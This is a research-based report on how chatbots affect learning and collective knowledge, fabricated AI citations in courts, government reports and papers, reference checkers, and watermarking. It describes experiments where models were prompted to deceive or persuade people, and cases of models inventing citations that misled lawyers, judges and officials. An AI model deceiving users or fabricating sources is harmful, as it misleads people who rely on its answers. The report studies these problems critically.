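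The people who learned from generated summaries spent less time learning and reported learning fewer new things. Their advice was shorter and varied less from person to person. To separate the effect of the format from any difference in the facts, a second experiment gave 1,979 people the same information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025) adds that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, found the advice based on model summaries less helpful and less trustworthy.

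These measures are mostly indirect. Someone who writes less about gardening may still know the essentials, and people who get a quick answer may underrate what they learned. The participants also received a fixed payment, so they had little reason to write good advice, though the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered to them.

*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, tested the factual beliefs of 1,147 people in the UK. Participants rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics using either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and then rated the statements again.

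Chatbot users and search users both ended up believing more true statements and fewer false ones. The estimated gain from researching a topic was 0.26 in the study's statistical model. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, with a 95 percent interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, about two minutes sooner than search users.

Luettgau and colleagues call the two methods equivalent, partly because this interval contains the whole range of differences they had defined in advance as negligible. But a finding of equivalence usually requires the interval to fit inside that range, because a wider interval leaves the question open. On these numbers, chatbots may have taught people anywhere from a third less than search did to 50% more. The trial is good evidence that the chatbots didn't leave people misinformed on these topics, but weaker evidence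 that they taught people as well as search did.

The four topics are also widely discussed, so the models had plenty of reliable text to learn from. The result may not hold for obscure questions, where data voids make false answers more likely.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT, Google and no help in two nationally representative American samples, one learning about crime rates and the other about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and about as much as Google users. Ash, Galletta and Opocher, in *BallotBot*, gave some Californian voters a chatbot that could draw on the official guide to the 2024 referendums, and gave others an ordinary digital guide. The chatbot group answered in-depth questions better and was less overconfident.

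Results from education vary more. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pooled 12 trials of personalised learning aids based on language models, with 955 participants. The aids raised knowledge by about half a standard deviation, but the evidence was of very low certainty, and a new trial could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, undergraduates who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but scored lower than those who studied in traditional ways.

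### Do people believe false answers?

In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 1,192 Americans rate 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them whether each statement was true, and they could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation by GPT-3.

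Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points respectively. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not measurably better protected. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading a deceptive explanation. Explanations were less convincing when they did not logically support the verdict.

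The researchers prompted GPT-3 to argue for the wrong answers and selected explanations that were relevant and coherent. They also seem to have mislabeled one example. The paper presents "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement, but the "deceptive" explanation, that the box is bright orange, is correct. This was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

Chatbots can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo about that theory or, in the control group, about something else. Arguing about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128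 of the model's claims and found one misleading and none false.

The effect has held up in later experiments. Boissin, Costello and colleagues found that it did not depend on whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert (*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs even when the AI is perceived as human*, 2025).

But chatbots can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for or against theories that 2,724 Americans were unsure about. A version without safeguards increased belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against one, and the standard version had similar effects. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it was much less able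 to promote the theories. A further conversation correcting the claims reversed the new beliefs.

People can also make worse choices on a chatbot's advice. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) let people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30 points. Human advisers paid to promote a fund had less influence.

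In all the experiments where people were misled, the researchers had told the model to mislead them. People would presumably believe an accidental error in much the same way, since they see only the answer. But none of these experiments shows how many false beliefs people pick up in ordinary use. That depends on how often they get a false answer, whether they check it, and whether they remember it.

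### Could a society come to know less?

A chatbot could inform each user well and still reduce what people know collectively. Economists and political scientists have modeled how this "knowledge collapse" might happen.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth looking for. Their judgment matters because a document in an archive is useless if everyone thinks it isn't worth going to read.

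The paper simulates a community of 25 people. The truth is a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, a person can pay for a sample from the whole curve, pay less for an AI sample that comes only from the middle, or do nothing. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more the closer their sample moves public knowledge to the truth, and they use past results to judge which kind of sample is better value.

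Peterson measures the gap between public knowledge, p, and the truth, q, by the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = (1/√2) × √∫(√p(x) − √q(x))² dx

It is 0 if the two curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. When AI samples cost the same as full ones, the distance after nine generations is 0.09. It rises to 0.22 when AI samples are 20 percent cheaper and to 0.40 when they are half price. This is the source of the often-quoted result that a 20 percent discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth. (The paper gives 3.2 times for half price, but its own distances imply about 4.4.)

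Most of this loss depends on two assumptions. The first is that the default AI sample leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over 40 percent of the true distribution. With a cut-off of two standard deviations, the effect is minimal. The second is that each new generation mistakes what the public already knows for everything there is to know, so the loss keeps growing. Without this assumption, the tails thin and then stabilize. People can also offset much of the loss if they quickly learn how valuable rare knowledge is.

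Models omit some things. When Peterson had two small models list twenty languages, 100 times each, they named Italian 508 times and a sign language once, although sign languages have slightly more users than Italian. But both models are old, and a person who wants to know about sign languages can ask a model about them.

Evidence on whether users' interests are narrowing is mixed. The gardening advice in Melumad and Yun's experiments became more alike, but *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) reports findings consistent with people exploring more widely when they use language models. Both could be true, because each person can see more of the web while everyone sees the same parts of it.

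### When good advice discourages learning

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different mechanism, which works even if the AI is accurate. In the paper's model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case also produce a little general knowledge that others can use, but they aren't rewarded for it. AI advice about the particular case gives people less reason to study it, so they produce less new general knowledge.

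Let X be the precision of general knowledge, which is 1 divided by the variance of the public's estimate. Its value in the next period follows from:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

Here e is the effort each person makes, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields. The last term, Σ², is how fast changes in the world make old knowledge obsolete.

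The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. In the model, a 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about ε percent, where ε is the elasticity of effort. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². But general knowledge also makes effort worthwhile, so the effort people supply is proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, the effort supplied falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks, and a small stock of knowledge dwindles towards nothing.

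When ε is above 4, there is also a level of AI accuracy beyond which general knowledge disappears, whatever its starting level. When ε is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces the stock of general knowledge, but the stock approaches zero only as accuracy grows without limit. In both cases, moderately accurate AI can make people better off, but very accurate AI eventually makes them worse off.

For this reason, Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making AI advice less precise. That would be hard to get right. When a very large number of people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy approaches a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the collapse threshold, which is more than 80 percent if ε is above 4. A regulator would then be aiming fairly close to the threshold without knowing where it is.

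The model makes the strong assumptions that advice about a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI, in the basic version, adds no general knowledge of its own. Yet the paper itself mentions that AI has helped design new proteins. In an extension where AI generates useful data without human effort, some general knowledge survives the collapse. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that the assumption about AI is getting harder to defend, that nobody will sell deliberately imprecise AI in a competitive market, and that the paper doesn't measure the elasticity on which the model's main result depends. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, complains that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next, which leaves out older people who pass on what they know.

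Other models suggest that the design of AI systems matters. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study systems that learn from people and then influence what those people believe. If such a system updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves learning. Systems trained on local or specialised data improve learning, and replacing them with one global system makes it worse in at least one respect. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people did better if they could relearn something for themselves when copying an AI's answer failed.

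Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that people contribute less. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies showing less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. These declines don't yet show a loss of knowledge, because some of the missing questions may already have had answers on Stack Overflow.

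Knowledge collapse remains a prediction until someone tests it, and a proper test would have to measure the elasticity. Researchers could compare occupations in which AI advice became accurate at different times, measure how much less people studied on their own, and then test their general knowledge without AI. To test Peterson's version, they could repeatedly survey which facts and sources a population knows, especially rare ones.

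### Invented cases in court

Courts provide the best record of accidental errors that people believed. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about generated falsehoods in legal filings, most often citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin counted 1,352 cases in April, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 on 23 November 2026.

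New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November, a pace that would bring it to about 200 by the end of the year. Some recent decisions may not have reached the database yet, but that can hardly explain the decline since the start of the year. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

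*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They were presumably the first to be misled, since few people would knowingly cite an invented case to a judge when anyone can look it up. Lawyers have made the same mistake. In the best-known early example, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In 2026 a senior English prosecutor cited an invented case to the High Court. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that the case came from an AI answer in an internet search.

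The database is less informative about whether judges were deceived. It generally includes a case only if the court "explicitly found (or implied)" that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so somebody noticed the problem in nearly every entry. The documented harm is mostly wasted time and money. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge who also worried about the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Some lawyers who relied on hallucinated material still won because they were right on the merits.

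But judges have issued a few rulings that contained false material. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia trial court relied on two nonexistent cases when it refused to reopen a divorce case. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the court's order. The wife pointed out the false citations on appeal, and in June 2025 the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order and fined the lawyer $2,500. If she had not appealed, the order would probably have stood.

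Judges' own staff have caused such errors too. In July 2025 Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer pointed out made-up quotations. The same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an error-filled order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in schools. Both judges later told the Senate that a staff member had used AI (ChatGPT in Neals's case, Perplexity in Wingate's) and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

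Nobody knows how many false citations have gone unnoticed. In most court cases the opposing side has a strong reason to check citations, which makes courts better at catching these errors than scientific journals are. That protection is weaker when neither side has a lawyer.

### Government reports

Government reports don't have an opponent whose job is to find mistakes. In the following cases, outsiders found the fabricated references after publication.

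In May 2025 the Make America Healthy Again Commission, led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the sources cited in the report did not exist. One was a paper on anxiety in teenagers, and the epidemiologist listed as its lead author, Katherine Keyes, said she had not written it. Researchers also told NOTUS that the report had misdescribed their real studies. *The Washington Post* found traces of OpenAI's software in some of the report's links. The White House blamed formatting problems and corrected the report, and the health department maintained that its substance had not changed. That September the commission published a strategy based on the report.

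In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported on them in August. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o. Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its fee, which totalled about A$440,000. The department kept the recommendations, though Rudge argued that nobody could trust them after such mistakes.

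A similar case in Canada took longer to discover. Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a health workforce plan. *The Independent*, a local news site, found at least four false citations in it in November 2025, six months after publication. Deloitte again stood by its recommendations.

In April 2026 South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. The news site News24 found that at least six of the draft's academic references were fictitious. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft within weeks and said the most likely explanation was that AI had generated the citations and nobody had checked them.

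These cases document wasted public money, a delayed policy, and readers misled about the evidence. They don't show that a government adopted a worse policy because of a fabricated reference. In the first three, the authors insisted that their conclusions were sound without the missing sources. That may be true, but if so, the references never supported the conclusions. Officials and consultants may also have stood by the conclusions simply because they didn't want to reopen finished work.

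Journalists had good reason to look closely at a report by Kennedy's commission or a policy on AI. Less prominent reports get less attention, so some of them probably still contain fabricated references.

### Has medical advice changed?

Nobody appears to have documented a fabricated reference changing the advice in a clinical guideline or the result of a systematic review. Concern about harm to patients is reasonable, since fabricated references are more common in review articles and most of the affected biomedical papers remain uncorrected, but that harm is still an inference.

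Systematic reviews are partly protected against fabricated references because reviewers have to open each study to get the number of patients and the results, which they can't do if the paper doesn't exist. Fabricated references can more easily get into the background sections of guidelines and into less formal reviews, where a writer may cite a paper for a single sentence without opening it.

Real papers cited for claims they don't support could do more damage, because a reviewer who only checks whether each source exists would not catch the error. Porter and Jick's letter on opioids, for example, was a genuine publication that was cited for claims it didn't support.

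## Which safeguards reduce the errors, and by how much?

Software can catch most fabricated references before publication, but people have to review what it flags, because many of the flagged references are real. Conferences that use both software and human review have kept hundreds of papers with nonexistent references out of their proceedings. It is much less clear that penalties or disclosure rules make authors more careful, and readers can't judge whether a text is true from a label that identifies it as generated.

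### How a reference checker works

The software that Xu and colleagues built for their audit of conference papers has a typical design:

1. It splits each reference into authors, title, year and place of publication.
2. It looks for the title in an index of computer science papers, then in Google Scholar, and then on the web. If nothing turns up, a language model splits the reference again, in case the software misread it, and the search restarts.
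3. It compares the title with the closest match and flags the reference if the two differ too much.
4. A person searches for each flagged work by hand.

For the comparison, the software counts how many single-character changes turn one title into the other. The usual score is:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes / length of the longer title)

Xu and colleagues flagged references that scored 0.9 or less. About 0.4 percent of references in real papers scored that low, as did half of those that models generated.

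Such a score does not reflect meaning. *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*, by Shmatko and Esau, gives the example of "Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone" and "Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone", which are two editions of the same book. The formula above gives them a similarity of 0.80, slightly lower than the 0.84 for "The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo" and "The Girl with the Golden Tattoo", which are different books. GPTZero, the company behind the checker, therefore has a language model judge doubtful pairs.

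Checking the DOI instead of the title doesn't solve the problem. In *The fake citation landscape*, Morley shows a published reference to a thyroid study that seems not to exist, with a working DOI that belongs to another article. He also shows a real dental trial with a DOI that doesn't work, which a typing error is enough to cause.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Fabricated references are rare, so even a good checker can flag more real references than fabricated ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a million references are fabricated. A checker that catches 90 percent of them flags 900. If it also flags 0.5 percent of the 999,000 real references, it produces 4,995 false alarms. Only 900 of its 5,895 flags, or about 15 percent, are then correct.

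In general, if b is the share of references that are fabricated, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

| Share fabricated | Precision with 0.5% false alarms | Precision with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.3% | 35% | 5% |
| 2% | 79% | 27% |

(Recall is 90 percent throughout.)

Xu and colleagues' results show the same effect with one piece of software. When they ran it on model-generated references, about half of which were invalid, 392 of the 400 flags they checked (98 percent) were correct. In published papers, where invalid references were rare, people confirmed only 739 of 2,530 flags (29 percent).

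The software wrongly flagged 1,791 of 2.2 million references, or about 0.08 percent, although Xu and colleagues had already removed cases where it had misread the text. This false-alarm rate is very low partly because the software flags a reference only when every search fails and ignores wrong authors and journals.

The recall is less certain. Xu and colleagues checked 400 references that had passed and found no invalid ones. But that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75 percent, which in 2.2 million references would mean some 16,000 missed cases, more than twenty times as many as they confirmed. The true number is probably far lower, but the sample is too small to establish that.

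### How good are the available tools?

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested 13 checkers on the same set of real and faulty references. Most of the faulty ones were artificial, such as real references with the authors swapped. The checkers wrongly flagged between 4.3 and 70.2 percent of the real references. The program with the lowest rate only looked up DOIs and found 22 percent of the faulty references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, found 92 percent but also flagged 16 percent of the real ones.

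If 2 percent of references were faulty, about 16 percent of the flags from the most precise of these tools would be correct. Kim and colleagues consider 2 percent realistic for a conference, but most of the audits of published papers found lower rates. At 0.3 percent, about one in 36 flags would be correct.

Access to databases made some models wrongly flag more real references. When Kim and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 use a lookup tool, it found 99 percent of the faulty references, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 13 to 43 percent. Models with such access tended to flag a reference as soon as one database lacked it, although every database lacks many real papers. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 did worse on recent work, wrongly flagging 76 percent of real papers from 2024 and 2025, compared with 41 percent of those in the main test set, which mostly dated from 2021 to 2023.

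In a better arrangement, a conventional program decided the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model. This setup found 99 percent of the faulty references, with a false-alarm rate of 3.7 percent. But Kim and colleagues wrote the conventional program while designing the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

Free tools did poorly in a small trial reported in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. The trial used 104 references from three documents, and 33 of those references had a serious problem, such as a wrong title or an untraceable source.

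| Tool | Problems found (of 33) | Real references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

An author can live with this, since checking 30 flagged references takes an afternoon. A publisher with thousands of manuscripts can't.

Commercial tools may be much better, but outsiders find it hard to tell. *CiteAudit* (2026) notes that most are proprietary and that their makers have not released a large, reproducible test. In GPTZero's own published figures, Shmatko and Esau report that its checker found 94 percent of 52 difficult fakes and wrongly called 2 of 419 real references fake, a rate of 0.5 percent. With only two errors, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from less than 0.1 to about 1.7 percent.

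Some tests don't measure false alarms. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a checker that flagged 94 of 100 known fabricated references from papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

Asking a chatbot whether a reference is real can be less accurate than tossing a coin. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models judged 38 percent correctly on average. The best, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56 percent by calling nearly everything invalid. The newer Claude models in Kim and colleagues' test did far better, so this result may already be out of date.

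These tools check only whether a work exists and its details are right. They don't find quotation errors, which seem to be the more common fault in text from models with web search.

### What conferences and publishers catch

The largest example so far is from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Naddaf and Quill report that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in submissions for 2026 and flagged 9,000, or 1.3 percent. If the false-alarm rate was the same as in GPTZero's own test, about 3,300 of those flags were wrong.

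At least three people looked at each paper whose references the software had flagged, and authors could appeal. ICLR (2026) acknowledges a "significant false positive rate", which included real papers in other languages whose titles the citing authors had translated.

About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references. ICLR rejected 779 submissions without review for violations of all kinds, so at most 779 of these manuscripts were rejected that way for their references. The rest, more than a fifth, must have been harmless or withdrawn by their authors.

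Human reviewers alone miss many citations to nonexistent literature. The organisers of the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected submissions in which reviewers noticed such citations, then ran software on the final versions of the accepted papers. According to ACL, they found nonexistent references in more than 100 of those papers, confirmed each case by hand and rejected the papers.

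Publishers' figures are harder to interpret. Frontiers told Naddaf and Quill that its checks flag about 5 percent of manuscripts for possible reference problems, but those problems include irrelevant and retracted sources, and some flags turn out to be false alarms. The political science journal that rejected a quarter of its submissions in January uses plagiarism software, which usually matches a real reference to entries in other papers' bibliographies. A partial match is suspicious, so the editor, Alison Johnston, looks up those references herself. IOP Publishing screens submissions to all its own journals with a tool from Grounded AI.

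Journals stop many bad references by rejecting manuscripts, but they rarely correct the reference lists in those they accept. Zhao and colleagues found that 85 percent of the bad references in accepted manuscripts survived to publication. Suppose submissions contain 1,000 fabricated references, and journals reject the manuscripts that contain 880 of them. If editing removes 15 percent of the other 120, then 102 get published, or about a tenth of the original number, which fits Grounded AI's experience.

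Rejection also doesn't permanently remove a reference, because the authors can send the same manuscript to a journal that checks less. If that journal publishes it, the number of published errors falls by less than any one publisher's figures suggest.

### Do penalties and disclosure rules work?

Several institutions now punish authors as well as rejecting their papers. In 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions show that they did not check a model's output. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director as requiring "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to nonexistent papers or a chatbot's comments left in the text. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that after the ban, an author's new papers must pass peer review elsewhere before they can be submitted to arXiv.

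Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Their doubts seem reasonable, since moderators let through nearly four-fifths of nonexistent references in 2025. The strict threshold protects innocent authors but may also spare many careless ones, because a single untraceable reference is rarely incontrovertible evidence.

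Conferences have set their own rules, and they define the offence differently:

- EMNLP, a conference on language processing, rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors in August 2026, according to Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026). Each had at least one reference with a nonexistent title, or at least three in which half or more of the authors were wrong.
- EACL, the European counterpart of ACL, will run every bibliography submitted for 2027 through GPTZero's checker and have senior organisers examine the flags. A single unverifiable reference can lead to rejection, and the authors may be excluded for 2027 and 2028.
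- Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws submissions with hallucinated references. Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision instead if the conclusions are unaffected.

How well a citation checker appears to perform depends on what counts as a hallucinated citation. A checker that ignores authors appears to perform poorly if a real paper listed with the wrong authors counts, while a strict checker appears to accuse innocent people if it doesn't. Kim and colleagues found that changing the definition changed which tool ranked first.

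A rule that punishes a single bad reference also needs careful human checks. If a checker wrongly flags 0.5 percent of real references, and its errors are independent, about 18 percent of papers with 40 real references will have at least one flag. The share at ICLR was evidently lower, as only about 5 percent of its manuscripts had any references flagged, rightly or wrongly. But an honest author could lose a publication and be shut out for two years if the people checking the flags were careless.

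Nobody has yet shown that such penalties deter anyone. EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* had warned that authors might be excluded for two years if their submissions contained hallucinated citations, but 258 submissions still broke the rules. Without a comparable count from the year before, we can't tell how many authors the warning made more careful. The penalties were also milder than threatened. According to Paperpal, the organisers barred authors from resubmitting the rejected papers that year, and recommended further restrictions only for 35 people with several rejected papers.

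Rules that require authors to disclose their use of AI seem to have had little effect. He and Bu (2026), in *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, compared more than 5,000 journals and found that AI-assisted writing had grown about as fast in those with an AI policy as in those without one. They also examined the full text of some 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed AI use. The policies failed because so few authors disclosed. The growth in AI-assisted writing alone doesn't show failure, since most of the policies allow it.

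Conferences can limit AI writing directly, but enforcing the limits may mean rejecting many submissions. In 2026, the organisers of a NeurIPS track for opinion papers decided to reject 178 submissions, 18.4 percent of the total, for breaking its limits on AI writing. They asked for evidence of substantial human contribution to another 123. The policy restricts how people write papers, and a paper written without AI can still contain a false reference.

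STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tests whether authors understand their own work. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may use AI, but each submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work. Preparing it will probably make that author read the paper more closely. The video wasn't designed to expose false references, though, and is unlikely to do so.

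### Is a fabricated reference misconduct?

Misconduct usually requires more than a mistake. Under US federal rules, for example, fabricating data is misconduct only if someone did it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Most of the disagreement is about whether pasting in unchecked references is reckless.

Naddaf and Quill describe a narrow rule proposed by David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who study research ethics. Nonexistent references would count as misconduct in reviews and studies of publications if they serve as data that directly support the conclusions. Resnik and Hosseini argue that inventing such a reference amounts to inventing data. A false reference in the introduction to a laboratory study would not count as misconduct, though Hosseini still wants journals to correct it publicly.

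ACL's organisers call any nonexistent reference a breach of publication ethics, whether a person or a model produced it, because authors vouch for everything they cite. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist whose name appeared on a false reference in a dental journal, compares a paper with hallucinated citations to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts".

NeurIPS was more lenient when GPTZero found fabricated references in at least 53 of its 2025 papers. It told Fortune (2026) that incorrect references don't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. Authors might, for instance, have described a real work to a model and asked it to format the reference. In a blog post sarcastically titled *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a critic asked what a single hallucinated reference implies about the rest of a paper, and whether organisers should retract, correct or reject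 such papers.

Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had a higher rate of hallucinated references, which suggests that false references tend to accompany other faults. But most affected papers contain only a few, and an author can copy a false reference from someone else's published paper. One bad reference therefore justifies a close look at the paper, but it is a weak reason to accuse anyone of fraud. Several invented sources for a paper's main claims are much harder to excuse, even if the author never meant to deceive.

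### Changing how authors make reference lists

Another approach is to make fabricated references harder to add. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* (Spinellis, 2026) suggests that every paper include machine-readable details of the works it cites, taken from the agencies that register DOIs. A journal's software could then compare these details with the agencies' records, and a made-up entry would fail immediately. A second check could compare the visible reference with the registered details.

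This would avoid most of the guesswork in splitting references and matching titles, but it works only for publications with a DOI. Just 46 percent of the real references in Kim and colleagues' test set, which came mainly from machine-learning conferences, included a DOI. The rest would still need a search. Spinellis points out that the check also can't establish that a work supports the claim.

Spinellis is sceptical of his own fix. He thinks many references serve only to make a paper look scholarly, and that they have lost their value as a sign of effort now that anyone can generate them. Einstein's first paper on special relativity had no references. Spinellis suggests that conferences require fewer references and stop demanding long surveys of earlier work. Authors would instead archive an AI-assisted literature search, including the queries, the documents it found and the analysis.

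Shorter reference lists would leave fewer references to check, and those left would matter more to the argument. However, readers also use these lists to find earlier work, and researchers depend on them for credit. An archived search might serve readers equally well, but only if it is good. Models seem to favour famous authors, and a search that overlooks obscure work would do so in every paper that relied on it.

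### Correcting what is already published

Few published papers with fabricated references get a correction, and an outsider often has to start the process. In one case reported by Retraction Watch, a hospital librarian in England, Jessica Waite, tried to find two articles for a colleague and discovered that the journals had published different articles in the cited issues. The references came from a paper in a Springer Nature journal, which contained many more fakes.

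Retraction can take months even when the errors are clear. The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its own editors, in which at least nine of the 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the editors to verify the references, was not satisfied with their answers, and retracted the editorial about six months after it appeared.

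Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error arose, for example through a translation tool, and show that the rest is reliable. More often, it finds broader problems. A correction is fairer to authors whose results are sound and shows readers which reference was false, while a retraction warns them about the whole paper.

Neither necessarily removes the false reference from scholarly indexes. Publishers normally keep a retracted article online with a notice, so its reference list stays available. A citation-only entry that an index created from that list can therefore remain, and if later authors have copied the reference, their papers will also support the entry. There seems to be no count of how often such entries disappear. To remove one, the publisher would have to correct the list it supplies to indexes, each index would have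 to update its records, and every other paper with the same reference would need the same correction.

### Watermarks and labels

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that software adds while a model generates text. Readers can't see it, but a detector can. Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023) described a simple version in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*:

1. Before each new token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" and a "red" part.
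2. It makes the green tokens slightly more probable, and the model then picks a token as usual.
3. A detector with the key repeats the division for every token in a text and counts the green ones.

If half the vocabulary is green each time, ordinary text should contain about 50 percent green tokens. For a text of T tokens with G green ones, the detector calculates:

z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 130 green tokens out of 200, z is about 4.2, which would happen by chance in about one in 100,000 texts without a watermark. If someone rewrites the passage and the count drops to 110, z falls to 1.4, which is common in text without a watermark. Paraphrasing with another model or translating the text can therefore remove the watermark. Short passages are also hard to identify. With 25 tokens and the same 65 percent green share, z is only 1.5.

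Watermarking is also weakest on factual text. After "The capital of France is", the software can't favour a green token without making the answer wrong. A watermark identifies only text from developers who use one, and anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave it out.

Labelling laws have similar limits. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, sound and video in a form that machines can detect. People who publish generated text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The act, as adopted in 2024, set these rules to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of existing systems more time to add the marking.

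Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have required visible labels on many kinds of generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn users. But when someone copies a paragraph into a new document, the hidden label is lost because the metadata stays with the original file.

Neither system would catch a generated reference that a researcher pastes into a paper. One reference is too short for a watermark, copying it removes the metadata, and the journal has editorial responsibility for the paper.

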